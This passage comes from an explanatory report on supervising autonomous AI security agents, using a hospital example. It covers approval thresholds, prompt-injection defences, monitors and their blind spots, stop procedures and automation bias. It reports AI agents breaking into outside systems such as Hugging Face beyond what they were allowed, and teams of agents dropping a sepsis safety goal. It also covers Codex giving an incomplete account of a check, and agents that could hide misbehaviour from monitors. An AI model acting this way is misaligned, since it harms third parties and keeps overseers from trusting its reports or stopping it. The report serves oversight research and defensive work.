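While an action awaits approval, an intruder can move from one machine to the next. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reports that attackers already build AI models into their workflows to automate reconnaissance and develop tools, which probably makes each minute of delay more harmful.

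A simple calculation shows when it makes sense for an agent to act on an alert without waiting for a person. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, *B* the damage that acting immediately would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm of acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is better on average if pB > (1 − p)C, that is, if p > C/(B + C). Suppose that wrongly isolating a laptop loses one hour of work, while letting an intruder spread from it loses 99. The agent should then isolate the laptop if there is more than a 1% chance that the alert is real. If a false alarm on a hospital ward's network lost 400 hours and waiting during a real attack lost 600 (both figures are invented), the threshold would be 40%. But the harm on a ward may be a death, and no hospital should let an agent convert a death into hours of work. This is a good reason to leave the decision to a person, even when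 waiting could do serious harm.

For the laptop, the hospital can approve the response in advance by specifying a trigger, an action, a limit and a way to undo the action. The rule might be, "If an office laptop contacts a known attack server, isolate it for 30 minutes and alert the analyst at once, at most five times per shift." A person still makes the decision, but does so beforehand, without time pressure and with the radiology department present. The limit also matters because an intruder who learns the trigger could set it off deliberately to lock staff out.

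An agent may do harm faster than a person can stop it. Raftari suggests comparing the shortest time in which an action could do harm with the time needed to alert someone and stop it. If the agent can delete a database in two seconds and the analyst needs four minutes to respond, watching the agent will not protect the database, so the system has to block such actions until a person approves them.

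### Letting the agent decide when to ask

No list of conditions will cover every case, so the agent needs some judgment about when to ask. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this decision as a game between an AI agent and a human. At each step, a trained model proposes an action, such as locking the radiologist's account. The agent chooses to act or ask, and at the same time the human chooses to trust the agent or oversee it.

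| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human may accept it, replace it or shut the system down |

The analyst can change the outcome in only one of the four cases. If the agent asks but the analyst is busy and trusts it, the result is the same as if it had never asked. If the agent acts without asking, the analyst cannot override it. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is too expensive or impossible, and to study what would make an agent defer voluntarily.

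Their main result depends on the incentives of the two players. Each player's value, V, is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The model assumes that both values contain a shared part, Φ:

V(agent) = Φ(agent's policy, human's policy) + U₁(human's policy)

V(human) = Φ(agent's policy, human's policy) + U₂(agent's policy)

A policy is a rule for choosing at each step. If the agent changes only its own policy, U₁ stays the same, so the agent can gain only through a rise in Φ, which the human shares. The human could still end up worse off if U₂ falls. A further "ask-burden" assumption, that asking is a burden, addresses this. Under both assumptions, if the agent benefits from acting where it used to ask, the change does not leave the human worse off.

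Overman and Bayati tested the idea in a grid world where an agent's usual route crossed lava. The simulated human didn't know the goal and picked random moves that avoided immediate danger. Near the lava, the agent learned to ask for oversight and the simulated human learned to provide it. Elsewhere, the agent acted without asking and the simulated human didn't intervene. The agent reached its goal without touching the lava. In the larger experiment, on tasks such as granting access to a smart lock, the game also reduced safety violations. A language model played the human in that experiment, so it shows that two models can learn to coordinate, but not that an agent and a tired analyst would.

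The assumptions are also hard to satisfy in a hospital. Overman and Bayati treat them as requirements that the designer has to meet when setting the rewards. The hospital would need rewards that reflect the harm of locking out a doctor during an emergency. Even then, an intruder who misled the agent about the situation could make acting look better than asking.

By contrast, the six cyber agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. The hospital can combine the two approaches by treating its record as a minimum, so that the agent may ask for approval more often than the record requires but not less often.

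### Measuring reliance on approval

Requests for approval delay the agent, and people who see too many of them start approving them without much thought. It helps to know how many requests an agent needs to make. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures. The first is the total number of human interventions in the tasks an agent completes successfully. The second, TCR@k, is the share of all tasks that it completes with at most *k* interventions each, so TCR@0 is the share it completes with no human help.

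The agent PRUDENTIA defends against prompt injection by labelling data as trusted or untrusted. Anything the model derives from untrusted data also counts as untrusted. If the agent decides on a consequential action after reading untrusted data, the system blocks the action until a person approves it. Earlier agents used such labels too, but they planned without access to the rules and ran into avoidable blocks. PRUDENTIA uses the rules when it plans so that it can avoid such blocks.

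A user can also endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows from it. For example, if an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once and let the agent do all ten without separate approvals.

Kolluri and colleagues compared four agents on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. With OpenAI's o3-mini, now an old model, the results were:

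| Agent | Human interventions | Tasks completed with none |
|---|---|---|
| Basic: asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic with data labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, an earlier agent that also hides untrusted data from its planner | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

Labels and hiding untrusted data accounted for most of the drop in interventions, and planning reduced them only slightly further with this model. Planning helped more with o4-mini, where PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 interventions compared with 36.8 for FIDES, though it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). On WASP, a test of web-browsing agents, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and no attack succeeded, while attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. The WASP tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, which the agent could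 do without reading anything an attacker had written.

The hospital's agent can't avoid such text, because its job is to examine what intruders leave behind. Endorsement would reduce the analyst's workload, but one wrong endorsement of a doctored log would allow every action the agent based on it. The measures also assume that people approve correctly, and data labels don't prevent the agent from making an honest mistake about the situation. A low count therefore means that the agent interrupts people less, which is useful, but the hospital still needs to check the quality of the decisions. It could plant a few requests in the analyst's queue that should be refused and count how many the analyst approves, a test that Raftari also proposes.

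### What official guidance recommends

The Australian Signals Directorate guidance is the most detailed official advice on these decisions. The US cyber agency CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May as joint work with its Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts and the US National Security Agency. The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading of this advice rules out version B, because an agent that can lock doctors out of their accounts is not doing low-risk work.

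AI developers, academics and government institutes who met in Singapore the same month were more permissive. They started from the view that people cannot approve every step of a long task. In their principle on human oversight, they call for human decisions at defined points, which organisations should set according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Between those points, people may watch the agent, review its actions in batches or use other AI systems to help. As an agent proves reliable, its operator can relax the requirements.

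Both positions recommend increasing autonomy in stages and would require approval for serious or irreversible actions. They differ mainly on where an organisation may begin and how far it may go. Neither quantifies how much good performance justifies a further increase, and in network defence, months of good performance may only mean that no serious intruder tried to get in.

In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, but repeated that organisations should start with lower-risk uses. It also asked for explicit limits on autonomous planning. The hospital could follow this advice by running version B with read-only access for the first few weeks. The agent would recommend locks and isolations, and the analysts would decide whether to carry them out. The security lead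 would compare the agent's recommendations with the analysts' decisions before giving the agent any power to act.

NIST, the US standards institute, is working on the technical side. Its control overlays adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI, and their proposed uses include systems with one agent and with several. The law firm Pillsbury describes another NIST project, a concept paper on how to identify and authorise software and AI agents. It also reports that NIST's AI centre asked health care organisations, among others, about the obstacles to deploying agents. This work bears mostly on the credentials and permissions in the hospital's record, and the hospital still has to decide who may shut down a ward.

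### When the agent is a team

Version B might run as a team, with one agent reading mail logs, another watching accounts and a third coordinating them. Someone then has to decide which agent looks after the safety of the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by giving the same job to one agent and to a team of nine agents (a project manager and eight programmers).

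In the first job, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was an average cost of no more than $1,000. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose which one to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the safety goal, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445 (27 × $4,000 plus 73 × $500, divided by 100).

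Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A hospital therefore cannot predict a team's behavior from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

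Several obvious remedies did not work reliably, including a group chat, peer review, safety-focused review, telling every agent that it was responsible, and requiring agents to pass concerns to the manager. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, helped more. Across models in the sepsis job, it raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team, compared with 24 points for a single agent. A safety document that the manager wrote beforehand added 15 points on its own, and the two together added 32. The lead alone had uneven effects on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1, so the combination was the safer choice.

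Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They recorded whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. When they adjusted for these three behaviours, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. But for the news recommender, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap with only one model. All five models were versions of Claude, and one of them, Sonnet 4.6, also classified the behaviour.

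These results count against advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes and that a human also approve those with high stakes. Srinivasan and colleagues tested code review, which is a different task from approving a lock or an isolation, but their results give little reason to expect a second agent to catch what the first missed.

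A safety lead would also be awkward in the hospital. In the experiment the lead could change anything, which on a live network would require the broad access that the agencies warn against. The hospital could instead limit the lead to pausing the other agents and calling the analyst. This fits the record better, but nobody has tested it. The closest variant in the study, passing concerns up to the manager, did not close the gap.

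## What do monitors watch, and how does an alert lead to a stop?

At 3:10 one morning in week nine, the hospital's agent locks the accounts of four radiologists within ten minutes. All four are at the same conference abroad and have logged in from their hotel. The authorisation record allows five locks or isolations per shift, so the agent has broken no rule. Someone would have to look at the four locks together to see the mistake.

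Stopping the agent takes several steps. A log has to record every lock, with the time, the account and the credential the agent used. Software has to flag four locks in one department as unusual. Somebody has to triage the alert, which means working out how serious it is and who needs to see it, and then escalate it to a person with the authority to stop the agent. Under the hospital's record, the analyst has that authority at night. If she decides to stop the agent, she needs a working control, and afterwards she has to check that the agent has stopped.

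Good detection achieves little if a later step fails. In late June 2026, a security tool at OpenAI detected suspicious activity by agents under evaluation, and responders traced it to the right evaluation. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop. About two weeks later, agents breached Hugging Face.

### What each record shows

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The hospital has five kinds of evidence about the four locks, and each has gaps.

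| Record | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool actions | The agent locked four accounts, and when | Why it did so, and what it never examined |
| Network and identity records | Which credential connected to which machine, even if the agent's own log is incomplete | Misuse of a permission that the agent legitimately holds |
| Reasoning trace | The agent took the four logins for a coordinated break-in | Anything that influenced the action but does not appear in the text |
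| Patterns across many runs | The agent has locked more accounts every week since week one | Harm within a single run, until it is too late to prevent |
| The agent's own report | "Four suspicious sessions blocked" | Whatever the agent left out or got wrong |

Network and identity records have the advantage that the agent doesn't write them. After the breach, OpenAI began setting a common baseline for such monitoring across its research systems and adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate work should touch. The hospital could create an account for a fictitious doctor. Any attempt to use it would warrant immediate review, and there would be few false alarms. But a tripwire only catches an agent or intruder that touches it, so the decoy account wouldn't detect someone using the four radiologists' real accounts.

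These records help only if the agent cannot change them. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, an article for METR, Rein (2026) argues that operators should protect the systems that record and display an agent's activity as carefully as any other critical security system. They should also treat all of the agent's output, including its reasoning, as untrusted. This matters most when another AI model reads the log, because prompt injection can mislead that model too.

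### The limits of reasoning traces

The reasoning trace is often the most useful record because it can show whether an action was a mistake or a deliberate breach of the rules when the action itself would look the same. If the agent wrote about a coordinated attack in its trace for the four locks, the analyst knows that it misread the situation. If it wrote that locking accounts is the easiest way to report a quiet night, she knows that the breach was deliberate, which is a much worse problem. A trace can also reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, which no record of actions can do.

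AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that it is now typical for one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning text. So far this has worked fairly well when done after the fact. Rein observes that the agents in recent incidents left a lot of evidence in their traces and logs, and that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers.

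There are several reasons not to depend on the reasoning trace. Nothing guarantees that the text a model writes before acting includes everything that led to the action. The model may write little or no reasoning before an easy step, and easy steps can still be harmful. The operator may also lack access to the full trace. For example, a hospital that rents a model from a developer may get only a summary. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor in AISI's tests, in some respects faster than expected.

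A clean trace is therefore only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and the hospital should not relax because of one. It should act on a trace that describes a plan to get around a restriction, because that is strong evidence of a problem. It also has to keep its network and identity records good enough to rely on alone, in case the traces stop being informative.

### Patterns across many runs

Some problems don't appear in any single run, such as the slow change in version B's conduct between week one and week nine. A group of agents can also pass information between runs, as OpenAI's agents did before the breach, so someone reading one run at a time would see only fragments.

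Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of this sort, in which the company checked roughly 481 million transcripts for cases where its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four.

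People could not have done the second stage, because at three minutes per transcript, 9.2 million transcripts would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work for one person. The first stage worked at this scale because it looked for a simple fact and left the judgement for later. However, it would miss any harmful transcript with no sign of internet access. The search was also retrospective, so Anthropic could use it to identify whom to notify but not to prevent anything.

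### What agents leave out of their reports

The quickest way to find out what an agent did is to read its own summary, and busy people often read nothing else. A summary can be accurate and still leave out the choice that mattered. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had to check a live connection to an outside service. Codex correctly reported that the check passed, but the response came from storage and Codex had never contacted the service. When the researchers reran the task with a review step that made Codex inspect the records, it corrected the claim and told the user that the live connection remained unverified.

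They ran each of five such tasks once with the review step and once without. The review step revealed the problem each time, but five pairs of runs are too few to estimate how often it would work.

To measure how well an AI monitor can find such choices, Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench, a benchmark published in October 2026. It has three sets of 100 software cases:

- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted several requirements from a task's documentation but left the code that implemented them. The monitor has to find the decisions in the code that the documentation no longer settles. One deleted rule, on how to score unanswered questions, could reverse a ranking of AI models.
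- In SilentSwap, they changed five behaviours in each program so that its existing tests still passed. For example, a program that counted only exact answers as correct might now accept answers with a similar meaning. The monitor has to find all five changes.
- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something a coding agent had done, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup. The researchers cut the record just before the objection. The monitor has to name the decision that the user most needed to confirm and cite the evidence for it.

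FeedbackTrace is closest to the analyst's problem because a real person objected and the monitor has to predict that objection from the log. Human reviewers checked the reference answers and agreed on about 93% of them.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models on the raw material, then on the same material organised by a program. For a session log, the program groups entries by what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it responded. The program uses no AI and makes no judgements. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the lowest and highest among the eight models.

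| Task for the monitor | Raw material | Organised evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: find the unspecified requirements | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| SilentSwap: explain what changed | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace: name the decision | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |
| FeedbackTrace: cite at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.34–0.55 | 0.37–0.61 |

The best monitor scored only about half marks for naming the decision that a real user later objected to. Organising the evidence helped most models but barely changed the top score. Two other AI models graded the first three tasks in the table. They sometimes gave different scores but mostly ranked the monitors in the same order. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

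The task was also easier than real monitoring in one respect, since the instructions told each monitor that there was something to find. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues mixed 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising with 50 that did not, and asked three models to tell them apart. With organised evidence, the results were:

| AI monitor | Flagged when it should | Flagged when it should not |
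|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna caught nearly all such decisions, but only because it flagged nearly everything it reviewed. GLM-5.3 was more selective, but if 10 of a company's 1,000 daily sessions contained such a decision, it would find five and raise about 158 false alarms.

Better logs alone would not fix this. When Sun and colleagues examined why three of the monitors failed on FeedbackTrace, they found that the monitors had been given the decisive entries in every case but had failed to identify their significance. On raw logs, these monitors cited a correct piece of evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest third of sessions, but only 42% of the longest third. Three months of version B would produce a far longer record than any of these sessions.

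AgentMonBench covers programming, where a monitor can compare the code with a written requirement. A monitor judging whether a hospital should lock out a travelling radiologist needs facts about the hospital that may not be in any log, so there is little reason to expect it to score higher. An AI monitor can still help find clear violations, such as an attempt to reach a forbidden machine. It is much less reliable at recognising that a permitted action was a bad idea, and an open-ended objective leads to many such actions.

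### Why most alerts are false

Because harmful actions are rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a large organisation's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. An AI monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, which is far better than the results for monitors in AgentMonBench on whole sessions. It raises 9 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones (0.005 × 999,990) a day. At three minutes per alert, one day's alerts would take a person about 250 hours to review.

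The organisation can add another check between the monitor and the people. If this check keeps 90% of the true alerts and only 2% of the false ones, about 108 alerts remain.

| | Monitor alone | Monitor and second check |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts per day | 9 | 8.1 |
| False alerts per day | about 5,000 | about 100 |
| Chance that a given alert is true | 0.2% | 7.5% |
| Time to review them all | about 250 hours | 5.4 hours |
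| Harmful actions that reach a reviewer | 90% | 81% |

The second check loses one in ten of the harmful actions that the monitor caught, but it helps a reviewer find far more of them. One reviewer on an eight-hour shift can look at 160 alerts a day. If she picks them at random from the 5,009 that the monitor raises, she will find one harmful action every three or four days. With the second check, she can review every alert and find about eight harmful actions a day.

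This assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the monitor. If the organisation uses the same model on the same log for both, the model will probably repeat many of its false alarms, and far more than 2% will get through. A check that uses another kind of record is more useful. For the hospital's four locks, that record could be the staff travel calendar, which would resolve the question in seconds.

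To catch more of the remaining 19% of harmful actions, the organisation can let the most serious alerts skip the second check, so that an attempt to delete security logs always reaches a person. It can also judge whole runs instead of single actions. If a harmful plan takes two steps and the system has an independent 81% chance of catching each, it will catch at least one of them 96% of the time (1 − 0.19²). The real figure would be lower because the steps of one plan tend to look alike. If the system catches only the second step, the first has already happened.

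### Is the alert in time?

An alert can be correct and still come too late. For oversight to prevent a harm, and not merely document it, the following has to be true:

T(detect) + T(decide) + T(stop) < T(harm)

T(detect) is the time from the start of the harmful activity to the alert, including any delay before the log reaches the monitor. T(decide) is the time taken by triage, escalation and the person's decision. T(stop) is the time from the decision until the agent can no longer act, and T(harm) is the time from the start of the activity until the harm occurs. The formula expresses Raftari's comparison, with the human side split into steps that an operator can time separately.

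Rein links to an OpenAI report about an agent that reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. The whole process took at most 168 minutes, and detection accounted for only about a tenth of it. Cutting detection from 15 minutes to five would have made the process about 6% shorter. A quicker decision or a quicker way to end the run would have saved much more time.

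An operator can also meet the condition by making harm take longer. Under the hospital's cap on locks, the agent would need several shifts to close a department, so the analyst would have hours to notice.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's own models as of August, distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which reviews activity separately from the work, from "blocking interventions" such as sandboxes and classifiers, which can prevent an action. Asynchronous review suits harms that develop slowly and actions the operator can undo, and the agent does not have to wait for it. An operator who relies on it for fast, irreversible actions can record the harm but not prevent it.

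After agents under test took unauthorised action against real people, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, and by October it had added real-time monitoring of evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Real-time monitoring shortens T(detect), but someone still has to be awake to decide whether to stop the evaluation.

### OpenAI's rules after the breach

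OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident gives the most specific public rules on how an alert should lead to a stop. Before the breach, OpenAI had monitored reasoning traces mainly where its staff used agents for coding, and much less in research runs. It has since extended this monitoring to the training and evaluation of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every run in which a model has tools. The monitors look for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards, among other things.

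The goal is for the system to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the recipients may end the experiment. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

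The duty to pause is the most important of these rules because it determines what happens when people are unsure. Without it, responders who find an alert ambiguous will tend to let the work continue, since stopping has an obvious downside and the danger is only a possibility. The rule also makes it harder to repeat the decision of late June, because the activity behind that alert was real and staff could hardly have called it a false positive.

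The timing condition's two 30-minute periods allow up to an hour between when the monitor flags the activity and the decision to pause. Detecting the activity and shutting everything down take additional time. This may be quick enough for an intrusion that develops over several days, but an agent that can copy a database in ten minutes will have finished before the first notification is due.

OpenAI estimates that its current system would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be right, but the company was judging its own system against an incident whose details it already knew. A page also doesn't stop the activity by itself, and the estimate doesn't cover what the staff would have done with the extra day. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported in October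 that a pilot exercise to stress-test OpenAI's internal monitoring had uncovered several new vulnerabilities, according to METR, an outside group.

OpenAI is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page. This is a sensible default for an evaluation, since a needless stop only wastes some computing time and delays the work. It would be riskier for the hospital, because if the defensive agent shut down whenever the analyst was away from her desk, an intruder could set off a few alarms and wait for the agent to stop. It would be safer for an unanswered alert to remove the agent's power to lock and isolate but let it keep reading logs and raising alerts.

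The rules were incomplete, and OpenAI still intended to specify which teams must join the response to an incident, and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. This matters because teams of people, like teams of agents, can leave a decision to one another. Experts outside the company also give such work a high priority. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists in AI and security what would bring the most benefit for the effort. Incident-response frameworks and playbooks came third, and a framework for managing the risks of agents, including continuous monitoring, came fourth. One of the paper's contributors co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring agents, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

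### Stopping the agent and checking that it has stopped

Stopping an agent can take more than ending its current run. The hospital's agent sleeps between events, so a timer may wake it 20 minutes after the analyst ends a run. It may also have started helper agents that carry on without it, or have actions waiting in a queue. To stop it fully, the analyst has to cancel the timers, end the helpers, clear the queue and revoke the credentials. Revoking the credentials matters most, because it also cuts off access for any copy she has forgotten about.

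A single control should do all of this, so that she doesn't have to do it from memory at three in the morning, and it should keep the logs and the agent's notes for whoever investigates. Large organisations also have trouble finding everything they need to stop. In August, OpenAI was still developing tools to identify and halt evaluations across the company by type of work, type of agent or task.

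To confirm that the agent has halted, the analyst needs evidence other than the agent's own message that it has shut down. The identity system should show no further use of its credentials, and a test login with one of them should fail. Network records should show no new connections from the machines it ran on. She should keep watching for longer than the agent's longest timer and check which of its changes are still in effect. The four radiologists will get back in when their 15-minute locks expire, but a blocked supplier might stay blocked until somebody notices.

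The hospital can rehearse this process. Once a month, without warning the night shift, the security lead could use the agent's credentials to do something harmless but forbidden, such as trying to open the decoy doctor's account. She would then record when the alert appeared, when the analyst decided and when the credentials stopped working. These measurements, which few operators are likely to have, would give the hospital real values for the left side of the timing condition. The drill would also show whether the stop control works before anyone depends on it.

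### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

Outsiders can rarely run such a drill on an AI company, so they must mostly judge its monitoring from documents. They have reason to want better evidence. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies quickly tightened containment in response to the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do.

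In its August risk report, Anthropic assessed the danger from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It judged catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is of a known kind or appears only in particular contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if it is unknown and affects the model's behaviour everywhere. An appendix describes how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models.

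METR published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. They believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

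After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who see only the published examples may therefore overestimate the monitoring, even if every published example is accurate. The finding also makes METR's overall conclusion less reassuring. If the risk is low mostly because the models cannot yet do enough damage, monitoring will have to improve as they become more capable.

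Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the monitoring system themselves. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR expects different terms for future reviews because Anthropic has announced that independent evaluators will get more access.

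## How well do people supervise fast automated systems?

Version B of the hospital's agent depends on a night analyst, who has to notice that four locked accounts are a mistake and take over the agent's work if she stops it. Psychologists studied people in similar jobs long before AI agents existed, mostly in cockpits and industrial control rooms, and found that even motivated people do this work badly.

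### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automating a plant leaves its operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly rare and difficult, and the operator gets less and less practice at them. Manual skills and knowledge both fade without frequent use. The operator also loses track of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for its state, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency does not have that time.

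The hospital's analyst has the same problem. She has let the agent sort the logins for nine weeks, so she has investigated few herself. When an alarm goes off at 3:10, she has to take on the hardest case of the night with little idea of what led up to it.

Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies, which found that people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that automatic alarms have to detect rare faults, although somebody then has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

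Bainbridge also identified a problem that more attention would not solve. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell which of its decisions to reject. She called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task" and thought operators could at most judge whether its decisions seemed broadly acceptable. A plant operator can at least compare readings with target temperatures and pressures, but a security analyst has no such targets for the objective "keep intruders out".

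### Situation awareness and automation bias

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. The psychologist Mica Endsley divided it into noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together and anticipating what will happen next. The analyst may notice four locked accounts, but she also has to understand that all four doctors are at the same conference and anticipate that one of them may be about to read an urgent scan.

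In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, an early kind of AI program, and then made the system fail. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on the problem to passively taking in information. This suggests that a security analyst who investigates some logins herself will be better prepared for a failure than one who reads about all of them.

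Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead to errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine raised no alert. Linda Skitka and colleagues measured errors of omission in a 1999 flight-simulation experiment. People with an automated aid missed 41% of events when the aid failed to alert them, while people without an aid missed 3%, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), an essay on approval prompts. At the hospital, the logins the agent ignores may therefore get less attention than they would without the agent.

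### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied errors in a national security task by surveying 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the UK and the US. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

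In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers said it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in training. They randomised whether the recommendation was right. They also scored each person's background in AI, based on knowledge, familiarity and experience. The table gives the estimated chance that a person would change their answer after advice from the AI.

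| Measure of AI background | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a little background in AI deferred to it most, and those with the most background deferred least. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. Confidence in the task also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers over 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

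These figures show how often people changed an answer, including when the change corrected a mistake. The figures in the right-hand column are also less certain, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. The results support teaching analysts more about AI than the basics, but they don't show how much training is enough.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a later experiment that gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer because of the AI in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about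 8% and 18%. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested (8.5%) as for one still in training (4.6%), while the description made little difference to the comparison group.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets also started out better at the task, identifying 77% of practice aircraft correctly compared with 52%, and took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. The comparison adjusts for practice scores and AI background, but not for whatever else distinguishes people who choose West Point.

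The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. Judging by the number of trials analyzed, the 45% figure seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI, so it is weak evidence of distrust.

Both experiments probably understate the hospital's problem. Participants committed to their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas the analyst usually learns what the agent concluded before she looks at anything.

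### Alert overload and AI assistants in security work

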